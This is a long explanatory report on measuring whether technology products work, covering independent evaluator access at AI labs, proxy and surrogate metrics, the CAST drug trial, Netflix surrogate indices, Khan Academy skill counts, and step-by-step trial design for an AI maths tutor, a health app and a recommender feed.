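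The first papers found that changing people's feeds did not reduce political polarisation, and Meta quoted Wagner's summary of this when they came out. The six-month experiment with browser extensions, which needed no permission, gives that finding some support because it found only a very small fall in hostility between parties. The two projects changed feeds in different ways, but neither suggests that a different ranking quickly makes people much less hostile.

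AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. According to the news blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly for analysing data.

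The first large test of publication rights came a few weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR still had the right to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It made those disclosures and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

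Disclosing the omission is much better than leaving evidence out silently, because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders can't examine it.

| Study | Who holds the data? | Who picks the outcome? | Who pays? | Who can hold back results? |
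|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's AI assistant | The university | Its own researchers, using course grades | The university employs the researchers | University staff, including the provost, wrote the paper |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | Google and its partners | Google and Fab AI, in advance; an outside firm wrote the test | Google.org and the Gates Foundation | Google and Fab AI, but the registration is public |
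| Meta's election research | Meta | The academics and Meta | Meta did not pay the academics | Nobody at Meta, according to Meta |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, partly using Anthropic's own index | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's AI | Anthropic can redact, and METR can say so |

The builder holds the data in all four cases, and at Anthropic this also affected the outcome. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR published both figures and suggested that they might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks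 than other companies' models.

OpenAI set similar terms for four outside groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay does little harm if the company waits for the report before releasing the model, but it could matter a great deal if the company releases the model first.

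## When is a system's own metric good enough?

A company may make thousands of small product decisions in the time one outside evaluation takes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. Nobody could arrange an outside test for each one, so without an in-product metric, companies would have to guess at most of these decisions.

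### Faults, small changes and early warnings

The number of exercises students finish in a maths app may be a poor measure of learning, but it is good enough for finding some faults. Suppose an update breaks the submit button on one old model of tablet. The number of exercises finished on those tablets drops to zero within minutes, and engineers can fix the button the same day. An end-of-year exam would show, months later, that a few students had done slightly worse than expected, and nobody would know why. The app's log also covers every user, including the few with old tablets.

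In-product metrics can also rule out a large benefit. In one of the Stanford trials, children without a helper used the AI reading tutor for 2.2 minutes a week, so a school can tell without a reading test that the tutor did very little for them. If they had used it for 45 minutes a week, the school would know only that it could have helped.

For small design changes, the problem is statistical noise. Netflix wants to know whether a change keeps members subscribed, but most changes affect this so little that only a very large experiment could detect the effect. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes a similar choice at the company between clicks and plays. Plays matter more to Netflix, but across 50 tested versions, the differences in clicks were about six times as large relative to the noise. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so Netflix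 would need at least 36 times as many people to measure plays as precisely as clicks. Its median test in this program already had about 5 million people in each group. Chou recommends combining the two metrics, with 52 percent of the weight on clicks in a test of that size and about 10 percent in a test with 25 million people in each group.

Teachers can use a learning product's logs as an early warning. *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data* (Gao, Leon and colleagues, 2024) used logs from students' first two to five hours in three products to predict their scores on outside tests months later. For one of the products, the maths tutor MATHia, about three-quarters of the students the model predicted would fail the state test did fail, but the model missed 56 percent of all those who failed. A teacher could reasonably use such a warning to decide whom to check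 on first, but not to decide who needs no help.

For the other two products, the researchers also had test scores from before the students started. Those scores alone predicted the later results about as well as the logs did, or better. A log can therefore predict exam results because strong students do well both in the product and on the exam, whether or not the product teaches them anything.

### How much should a good figure change your mind?

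The answer depends on how often the same figure would appear if the product didn't work. Take 100 new products, of which 30 work, so that a buyer who knows nothing else should give each a 30 percent chance. Suppose the in-product metric looks good for 90 percent of the products that work and for 80 percent of those that don't. Then 27 of the 30 and 56 of the 70 have good figures, and

chance that a product with a good figure works = 27 ÷ (27 + 56) ≈ 33 percent

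The buyer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose each product has a randomised trial with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate. These trials give positive results for 80 percent of the products that work and 5 percent of those that don't.

chance that a product with a positive trial works = 24 ÷ (24 + 3.5) ≈ 87 percent

By Bayes' theorem, the result depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A good figure is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely if the product works as if it doesn't, while a positive trial is 16 times as likely. It would take 24 independent good figures to match one positive trial. The same hints and dropouts inflate all twelve monthly figures from the same app, so the last eleven may add very little to the first.

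The buyer learns more from a bad figure than from a good one. In this example, 17 products have a bad figure, and 3 of them work, so a bad figure lowers the chance that a product works from 30 to 18 percent.

The 0.9 and 0.8 are invented. A metric that is hard to inflate would be much better evidence. If only 20 percent of useless products had good figures, a good figure would raise the chance that a product works to 66 percent.

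The 87 percent also depends on the trial measuring the right outcome, because a false-positive rate of 5 percent allows for chance but not for a faulty proxy. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the outcome the company cared about and counted how often a test of the proxy alone would have approved them. If effects on the proxy and on the outcome have a correlation of 0.8, Chou's assumptions give a false-positive rate of about 28 percent with 1,000 users in each group and 45 percent with 20,000. The larger test does worse because it is better at detecting changes in the proxy.

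### What a proxy must do to replace an outcome

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because it can take years to find out whether a drug saves lives. They use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a proxy that replaces a trial's main outcome. Under a strict standard that the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome.

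The key requirement, which *Informed decision‐making* explains, is that the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effect on the outcome. In a simplified form, with T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment,

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. For a maths app, students with the same score in the app must do equally well in the exam on average, whichever version they used. The invented app with hints doesn't meet this condition, because students who score 90 percent with hints will do worse in the exam than students who score 90 percent without them.

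Researchers often check Prentice's main requirement by adjusting for the surrogate and seeing whether the treatment's effect on the outcome loses statistical significance. This is one of four conditions in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis. In a small trial, though, the effect may lose significance only because the data are noisy. The check also requires a trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, so nobody can validate a proxy from the proxy alone. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and most useful proxies will meet it only roughly.

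A metric is not good enough just because it correlates strongly with the outcome. People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning 1,498 heart attack survivors to a placebo or to one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of dying and 3.6 times its risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat.

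A clinic that judged the drugs by counting extra beats would have thought they were working. But a damaged heart can cause both the extra beats and the deaths, so removing the beats need not remove the danger. The drugs also added a new danger. Two patients with equally few extra beats could therefore have very different risks if only one was taking the drug.

Doctors may also have applied the CAST result too broadly. The same review of flecainide argues that they extended it to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover. Like evidence that a proxy works, evidence that it fails may apply only to the group of patients studied.

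A video service can have a similar problem. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to be subscribers next year, but a change that gets people to watch more doesn't give them more free time. If the company ignores this, it can approve a change that raises engagement now and lowers retention later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains this problem, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

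### Combining several early signals

One early signal rarely captures everything a change does, so a company can combine several into a surrogate index, a method that the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed. The company uses old data that contain both the early signals and the long-term outcome to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the signals. It then runs a short experiment, applies the formula to everyone in the treatment and control groups, and compares the average predictions.

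In an invented example, a video service finds that

predicted hours over six months = 10 + 4 × (hours in week one) + 3 × (active days in week one)

A new ranking raises first-week viewing by 0.5 hours but lowers active days by 0.2. The predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 extra hours over six months. An engineer who looked only at active days would have rejected the ranking.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The treatment and control groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early signals must capture all of the change's effect on the outcome, as Prentice required. They must also predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old data.

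A company can break the last assumption by optimizing for the signals themselves. A participant in a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues held with 26 experts gave an example. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team then sends every user a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, so the formula predicts a gain on day 60, but that gain may not happen.

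In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Netflix tested how well early figures predict later ones. For 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms, they used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. The prediction and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no effect" would have been right for the roughly four in five versions that had no significant effect after 63 days.

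Of the versions that the early figures would have approved, 79 percent had a significant benefit at 63 days and none had a significant harm, although the early figures missed 35 percent of the versions that had such a benefit. These numbers imply that early approval was at least 14 times as likely for a version that later succeeded as for one that didn't, which makes it almost as informative as the positive trial in the earlier calculation.

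However, success in this study meant a gain in Netflix's own figures after two months, a period that included the first two weeks. The early figures predicted the later ones well, but the study did not test whether members were any happier with what they watched.

Netflix has since built a metric that combines several early signals, using a formula fitted to the results of past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a check of the metric on 123 past tests of changes such as new recommendation algorithms. Netflix then adopted the metric and had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper came out. Learning from experiments has an advantage over comparing users, because random assignment spreads people with a lot of free time evenly across the groups.

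The workshop experts agreed that effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run. Changes to the quality of what people see are one exception. Facebook switched off some of its protections against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

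Short tests may therefore be least reliable for some of the changes that matter most to users. The experts, many of whom worked for the platforms, acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. They still concluded that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and that even a few are very useful for checking an early metric.

### Six hours a year on Khan Academy

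*Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, by Taryn Eames of the University of Toronto and four co-authors, provides some of the best evidence for an in-product metric. They studied more than 200,000 students over three years, in school districts that had licensed a version of Khan Academy linked to the MAP Growth test. Classes that practised for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD in maths compared with no practice. The gain rose roughly in line with practice time, to a projected 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week.

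Students who mastered more skills also tended to have higher test scores. Stronger students gained more than weaker ones for the same amount of practice time. The gains were more equal when measured by skills mastered, according to co-author Emma Brunskill in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills*. She recommends that teachers focus on students' progress through the skills instead of their time on the platform. This is a point in favour of the skill count, because a newly mastered skill seems to represent a similar gain for strong and weak students, while an hour of practice doesn't.

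The study was not randomised, so the researchers had to account for keen students and good teachers in other ways. Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that they replaced each student's practice time with the average for the rest of the class, so a student who becomes keener on maths and practises more doesn't change her own figure. They also compared students and teachers with themselves in other years.

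It is still possible that classes practise more in years when something else also improves. If teachers had simply taught better in those years, one might expect reading scores to rise too, and the researchers found no sign of that. But a new maths textbook or an extra weekly maths lesson could raise both practice and maths scores without affecting reading scores.

The size of the effect is somewhat reassuring. At about 0.005 SD per hour of practice, it is smaller than the 0.0072 SD from the randomised trial in Tennessee. If motivation or better teaching had greatly inflated the result, we would expect it to exceed the trial's, although the Tennessee estimate is imprecise and covers only students who were behind in maths. The projected 0.085 SD is also only a third of the 0.26 SD that Khan Academy reported in 2022 for students who used the program as recommended.

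Two of the five authors work for Khan Academy, and Brunskill serves on its research advisory board. The study's public replication package (2025) includes the code but not the data, which belong to Khan Academy and NWEA, the maker of the MAP test. Outsiders can ask Khan Academy for access.

Khan Academy researchers Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz found that each skill a student learned beyond the previous year's total was associated with extra growth equal to 0.5% of what NWEA expects for the year. A typical fifth-grader should gain about 10 points on the MAP test, so 30 more skills would correspond to about 1.5 extra points. In Newark, Khan Academy compared skills learned with scores on New Jersey's state test, which has no link to its software. Grimaldi reports that 60 more skills could almost double a student's average yearly gain. Khan Academy ran both studies and neither was randomised,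 but a close match between the software and the test is a less likely explanation for the state-test result.

These results don't apply to other products. Darling-Aduana and Capers (2026), in *Evaluating a Personalized Online Learning Tool for Academic Recovery*, studied i-Ready in one school district and found that students who used it did better on standardised tests. It seemed to help most when students used it for 40 to 100 hours a year, many times as long as the average student used Khan Academy. Both researchers work at a university, whereas the earlier studies behind i-Ready's official ratings came from its maker or people working on its behalf.

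### A test to apply to any metric

A reader who sees a claim such as "our students mastered 40 skills each" can ask whether anyone has checked the metric against an outcome measured outside the system, for similar users, on the same version of the product, and since the metric became a target.

Khan Academy's skill count passes the first part, because researchers have compared it with the MAP test and a state test. It does fairly well on the second for ordinary school classes, but less well for an adult learning alone. An average can also hide groups for whom the metric fails. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a method for finding these groups. A school could start by checking its strongest and weakest students separately.

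The count does worse on the third part. The data in the large study end in 2023, before the redesign of Khanmigo and the plan to count corrected answers towards mastery.

The fourth part has no published answer. Khan Academy now recommends the count to districts and uses a version of it as a goal for its own staff. A teacher who wants a higher count can assign easier skills, and a student can repeat familiar ones from an earlier grade, which neither would have had much reason to do when nobody was watching the count.

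A district can still use the count to spot a class that has stopped practising. It should compare the count with this year's test scores, which it already has, before treating a higher count as evidence of more learning. If this year's students have many more skills than last year's but the same scores, a skill probably no longer means what it did in 2023.

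## How is an independent outcome test designed?

A school district can check its software's skill counts against test scores it already has, but it needs a trial to measure how much the software adds to students' learning. Suppose a district has 180 middle-school maths classes of 25 students each and wants to buy an AI maths tutor. The maker reports that students elsewhere mastered an average of 40 skills in a year. The example is invented, but a real district could follow the same steps.

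### Start with the claim

Before looking at any data, the district should write down the sentence it hopes to complete at the end. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a template for such sentences. For the tutor, it would give something like this:

*In grades 6 to 8 of this district, assigning a class to the tutor changed scores on the state maths exam by __ SD, compared with the usual practice materials, over one school year.*

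The maker's 40 skills don't fit the template, because that claim has no comparison and no outcome outside the product.

The comparison is the hardest part to choose. Comparing the tutor with usual practice makes sense for a district deciding whether to buy anything at all. But suppose the tutor costs $40 per student and beats the usual worksheets by 0.10 SD, while a free practice program beats them by 0.08 SD. The district would be paying $40 per student for an extra 0.02 SD. A district that could easily adopt the free program should compare the tutor with that program instead. The difference will probably be smaller, though, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many students.

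Both groups should also practise for the same amount of time, or the trial will partly measure extra practice. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English students take at 16. The comparison students spent the same 30 minutes a week revising the same topic with any other materials they liked. Some used rival digital platforms, so the trial estimates what Medly added to ordinary revision.

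In September 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed that evaluators write an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that link a measurement to a claim. The evaluator starts with the decision someone has to make and works back to the evidence it requires. An evaluator who starts with the available logs will tend to end up with a claim about whatever the software happened to record. The contract covers five ways in which the evidence can fail to match the claim:

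| Mismatch | What can go wrong | What the district would write |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The measure isn't the ability in the claim | Solving maths problems unaided, measured by the state exam |
| Exposure | A count has no denominator | All 4,500 students for a full year, including those who never log in |
| Domain | The evidence comes from other conditions | Ordinary lessons in this district, without extra staff from the maker |
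| Capture | Nobody knows how the records came about | How the software counts a minute of use, and what happens to missing scores |
| Governance | An interested party controls the evidence | Who holds the data, picks the comparison group and publishes |

The contract is only a proposal based on self-driving cars, and Lin and colleagues leave open how well it would transfer to other fields. A good trial plan would contain most of it anyway. The contract's most practical advice is to settle these points before the product is in use. If the tutor doesn't record which version each student used, nobody can work it out a year later, so the district should require this record in the purchase agreement.

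### Choose a test the maker hasn't seen

The state exam suits this claim because the maker doesn't write it or see the questions beforehand. A test made of old exam questions would be weaker, since the tutor may have drilled students on them. The district should also keep new exam scores out of the software until the trial ends. Otherwise the maker could use them to tune the tutor to the exam.

A broad exam may miss much of what students learned, while a narrow test can make the tutor look more effective than it is. The district can use both, as long as it decides in advance which result will determine whether it buys the tutor. An outside exam board could write the narrower test from the district's curriculum, without seeing the tutor's lessons.

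If only the narrower test improves, students have probably learned some of the year's topics, but not enough to change their exam results much. If only the exam improves, the district should suspect chance, because it's hard to see how a tutor could raise general maths skill without helping with the topics it taught. In *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*, their analysis plan for the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) promise to discuss any disagreement between the MAP test and the state exam.

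Someone who doesn't know which students had the tutor should mark any written answers. In the Medly trial, AI marked the answers, and the teachers who ran the trial in their own classes checked the marks. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are no substitute for independent marking.

### Give the data to someone else

The maker wants a good result, and the official who chose the tutor may too, so a university team or research firm should hold the data. The district's testing office can send scores directly to that team, with code numbers in place of names. The maker can hand over its usage logs every month so that it can't revise them later. It should not see any scores until the team has finished its analysis.

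Other researchers should be able to rerun that analysis. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project that reanalysed data from published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74 percent of the time, but closely matched its figure only 34 percent. Honest analysts make different choices, so a district shouldn't treat one team's figure as exact.

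### How many classes does the trial need?

The evaluator, not the district or the maker, should randomly choose which classes get the tutor. The number of students needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If the evaluator could assign each student separately, the formula would be

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 sets a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power. For an effect of 0.10 SD,

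2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 = 1,568 students per group

Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores tend to move together, and 25 classmates provide less information than 25 unrelated students. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.1, the trial needs more students by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

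1,568 × 3.4 ≈ 5,330 students per group

That is about 213 classes in each group, and the district has only 180 in total. Fortunately, it also has last spring's scores. Much of the difference between students in May was already there a year earlier, and the evaluator can subtract the part that the old scores predict. If they explain 58 percent of the variation, both between and within classes, 42 percent remains:

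5,330 × 0.42 ≈ 2,240 students per group

This comes to 90 classes in each group, so the district has just enough.

These assumptions are realistic. Oreopoulos and Low's plan uses an intraclass correlation of 0.095 and earlier scores that explain 58 percent of the variation. With 56 school grades to compare, they calculated that their trial could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.16 SD. That is about twice the effect they found in the better year, so they would have needed roughly four times as many grades to detect it reliably.

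Extra students in each class help only a little. If every class had 50 students instead of 25, the trial would still need about 78 classes per group. An evaluator with money for more testing should add classes or schools.

Assigning individual students would require far fewer participants. About 660 students per group would be enough if the analysis used last year's scores. Harrison and colleagues could assign students individually because Medly could block the comparison students from the relevant lessons. Individual assignment would be riskier for a tutor that classes use all year, because students may share screens and teachers may change their lessons for everyone. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomising at a level that takes account of how people affect one another.

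Students in the comparison classes may also use a chatbot at home. If a fifth of them got the full benefit of the tutor that way, a true effect of 0.10 SD would appear as 0.08 SD. The district would be right to use the 0.08 figure, since those students would have had the chatbot anyway. A researcher who wants to know whether AI tutoring works at all would need to ask students what they used and adjust for it.

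*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent. That would raise the number of classes by about 70 percent, to 152 in each group. The usual threshold seems good enough for one district's purchase, but the stricter one makes more sense for a claim the maker will advertise across the country.

### Write down the analysis first

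If the tutor had no effect and the evaluator tested ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The evaluator should therefore record the main outcome, which students will be included and the method of analysis in a public registry before anyone has seen a score.

Small choices, such as how to handle careless tests, can also affect the result. In their AEA RCT Registry plan, the NUMI researchers suggest treating a test as careless if the student answered nothing or finished in under three minutes. Without a written rule, an analyst could try cutoffs of two, three and four minutes and keep the one that gives the best result. The researchers planned to leave careless tests in the main analysis unless removing them would "materially affect interpretation", which still lets them choose after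 seeing the results. The district should write one rule into its plan and keep to it.

The date of the plan also matters. Oreopoulos and Low dated theirs 13 May 2026, after four of the trial's five terms. They say that, before analysing outcomes, they decided which schools and students to exclude, but an earlier plan would have let readers check this.

### Test without help, and again later

Students should take the test under supervision, without the tutor, phones or other AI tools. The state exam in May already works like this, but some students will have used the tutor the day before. The evaluator should therefore test both groups again in September, with new questions, after a summer without the tutor. The Medly trial measured learning over four weeks and had no later test, so its result of 0.33 SD may include some gains that soon faded.

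A district might object that a test without AI is artificial because its students will have AI at work. The district could add a test in which both groups use the same AI tool, but a good result on that test wouldn't show that students can do the maths themselves.

### Count every student

The evaluator should report the intention-to-treat effect, which requires a score from every student in both groups. The state exam makes those scores easier to collect, because a student who moves to another school in the state will usually still take it.

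Losing some students reduces precision only slightly. If a tenth of each class missed the exam, the trial would need only two or three more classes per group. The bigger danger, as in the German app trials, is uneven dropout. In the Medly trial, 30.7 percent of the 929 students who took the first test missed the second. The Medly group lost 27.7 percent of its students, and the comparison group lost 33.2 percent.

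The missing students are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the groups, but they could explain part of it. After adjusting for the first test, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the comparison group 11.39. If the missing comparison students had scored like the rest of their group, the missing Medly students would have had to average about 5 marks to erase the difference, or about 9 to halve it. The district's evaluator should include a calculation like this in the plan and send someone to test a random sample of the absent students.

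### Publish the result in marks as well as SDs

The district, the maker and the evaluator should agree in writing that the evaluator will publish the result by a fixed date, whatever it is. The report should give the effect in ordinary units as well as in standard deviations (SD), because the same gain can equal very different fractions of an SD in different studies. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses 197 studies of education programs in low- and middle-income countries. Reading one more word per minute counted as 0.03 SD in one study and 0.55 SD in another. Only 23 percent of the papers reported effects in both forms.

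The differences arise because an SD depends on how much the students in a study vary. Suppose the tutor helps students get one more question right on a 40-question exam. If scores have an SD of 8 questions, the effect is 0.125 SD. In a remedial group with an SD of 4 questions, the same gain is 0.25 SD.

The range in Rossiter and colleagues' data is extreme partly because many of the children could barely read, so their scores hardly varied. The range would probably be narrower for American maths exams. Ordinary units also have limits, since an extra correct answer may mean more on a hard exam than on an easy one. Rossiter and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results in both ordinary units and standard deviations (SD), along with the spread of scores used to convert between them. The district might report that students with the tutor got 0.8 more questions right out of 40, or 0.10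 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.17 SD.

### When the tutor changes during the trial

The maker will probably update the tutor several times in a year. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version of the AI model, which is realistic for a trial of a few weeks. Over a full school year, however, it would deny students improvements and produce a result for a version the maker no longer sells.

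The evaluator could instead allow updates and record them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with biology problems. A new model came out halfway through the study, and the researchers gave participants access to it. They found no significant effect on the results, but only 11 percent of participants had used the new model, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

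Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015), in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, suggest testing the idea behind an app and letting the details change. Before the trial, researchers write down what must stay the same. The paper's example is MyFitnessPal, which helps people lose weight by having them set goals and record what they eat. Letting users scan barcodes would be an acceptable change, because it only makes recording easier. Adding social networking probably would not be acceptable, because encouragement from friends is another way of changing behaviour.

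For the maths tutor, the fixed idea might be that it responds to a mistake with questions and never gives the answer. The maker could then speed it up, but couldn't add a button that reveals the solution. Staff who update the tutor could see how students use it but not how the comparison group is doing, so they couldn't steer the trial towards a better result. Mohr and colleagues wrote before today's AI tutors existed, and their rule is harder to apply now because a new language model may start giving away answers without anyone deciding that it should. The evaluator would therefore need to check samples of conversations after each update.

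A district can also keep measuring after the first trial, in three main ways.

**A standing holdout.** The district gives the tutor to most classes but keeps a small random group on the usual materials. Comparing the two each May shows what the current version adds. The maker can do something similar by keeping some users on an old version, but that shows only whether its updates helped, not whether the tutor itself does. A small holdout makes the comparison less precise. With 18 of the 180 classes in the holdout, the smallest effect the district could reliably detect would rise from 0.10 to about 0.17 SD. The district could pick new holdout classes each year so that no student goes without the tutor for long, but it would then learn little about the effects of using the tutor for several years.

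In a **staggered rollout**, the evaluator assigns a third of the teachers by lottery to start in each of three years. Teachers who are still waiting serve as the comparison group. This suits a district that can't train everyone at once, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. The analysis must compare teachers within the same year, or an easier exam in the second year would look like a benefit of the tutor. The comparison ends once the last third has started, so a district that wants to test later versions will still need a holdout.

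Harrison and colleagues describe an AI tutor as a "moving intervention" and recommend running many short randomised trials as it changes. The first trial gives an early sign of an effect, and later ones test whether it recurs with other students and versions. Researchers then look at the whole spread of results. The Medly estimate has a margin of error of about 0.15 SD, which averaging four such trials would halve. But if all four used tests that closely matched the lessons, the average would still overstate the effect. Medly paid for the first trial, so registering the whole series in advance would also help, because it would make a disappointing later result harder to leave out.

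For this district, I would start with the year-long trial and then keep a holdout of about 20 classes. Short trials would be most useful for choosing between versions of the tutor.

### Collecting reports from users

A trial measures only what its designers thought to measure, so it could easily miss that an AI tutor teaches a wrong rule for negative numbers to the few students who write to it in Spanish. Those students or their parents might notice the mistake.

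*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such reports systematically. Anyone affected by an AI system can report a problem, and an organisation looks for patterns in the reports and acts on them. The system's maker could run this process itself, but it might ignore the findings. A customer running it, such as a school district, could change how it uses the product. An outside nonprofit would have only the reports as evidence and couldn't fix the system, but it could publish what it finds.

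The test is modeled on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report rarely shows that a vaccine caused the problem, so officials look for problems reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. These reports helped show that the increased risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination was mostly limited to younger men.

In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share, and the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommender as a result.

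User reports can't replace a trial, because people mostly write in when something has gone wrong. Suppose 60 parents at one school and 10 at another complain that an AI tutor gives away answers. The tutor may be behaving worse at the first school, or that school may have sent parents a link to the complaint form. People can also send false reports, and those with the least time or confidence may send none. Many outside projects also depend on foundation grants and close when the grants end.

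The evaluator should use the reports to decide what to investigate. After the 60 complaints, the team could draw 500 conversations at random from each school and count how often the tutor gave the answer. That would show how common the problem is, which the complaints can't.

### Adapting the design to a health app

A trial of a health app can usually assign patients individually, so its sample size doesn't need to be multiplied by a design effect. It may also be designed to detect a larger benefit. Detecting a benefit of 0.30 SD takes about 175 patients per group, before allowing for dropout.

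The outcome should be measured outside the app wherever possible. For a diabetes app, this could be an HbA1c test run by laboratory staff who don't know which patients have the app. Clinic records can add prescriptions and hospital visits, including those of people who stopped using the app. For a depression app, the evaluator should hire interviewers who don't know which group each patient is in, and ask patients not to mention the app to them.

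It matters whether the interviewers know who had the treatment. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies and concluded that trials probably overstate benefits when the people assessing outcomes know this. An earlier review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, puts the exaggeration at about 0.23 SD for outcomes that involve judgement. That is most of the 0.30 SD effect found in the least successful of the German app trials. Studies that also included objective outcomes, such as deaths, found almost no exaggeration on average, so there is good reason to prefer a laboratory value where one exists.

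The comparison group should get something useful, like the workbook in Limbic's trial. The plan also needs a rule for stopping the trial if patients given the app get worse.

### Adapting the design to a recommender

A video service could run a similar trial at very little cost because it already runs A/B tests. For a year, it would give a random 1 percent of users a simpler feed, such as the newest videos from channels they follow. An outside survey organisation would then email random samples from both groups and ask whether the time they spent on the service last month was worth it. The delay matters because people may judge an evening differently once it is over. The survey should also go to people who have closed their accounts.

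The effect of a feed on someone's life is probably small, so the survey would have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,400 answers per group. If a fifth of people reply, the organisation must contact about 87,000 people per group. A 1% holdout at a service with 10 million users would contain 100,000 people, so this is feasible. The evaluator should pay for replies and compare the two groups' response rates, because four in five people would still not have answered.

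A holdout can't measure how the recommender changes what creators make, and neither can the browser-extension experiments. If the recommender rewards angry videos, creators will produce more of them, and users with the simpler feed will see those too. The comparison would then understate the recommender's effect on everyone. A holdout also requires the company's cooperation, while the extension experiments don't.

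## Can rules and payment make independent measurement routine?

Few school districts or clinics will run a trial like the ones just described, but governments can require measurement as a condition of paying for a product or letting a company operate. Germany has begun to do this for health apps, and Medicare for digital care of chronic illness. Older US rules cover school programs, and European Union rules cover the largest online platforms. The schemes differ most in who does the measuring.

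### Germany: the maker asks the patients

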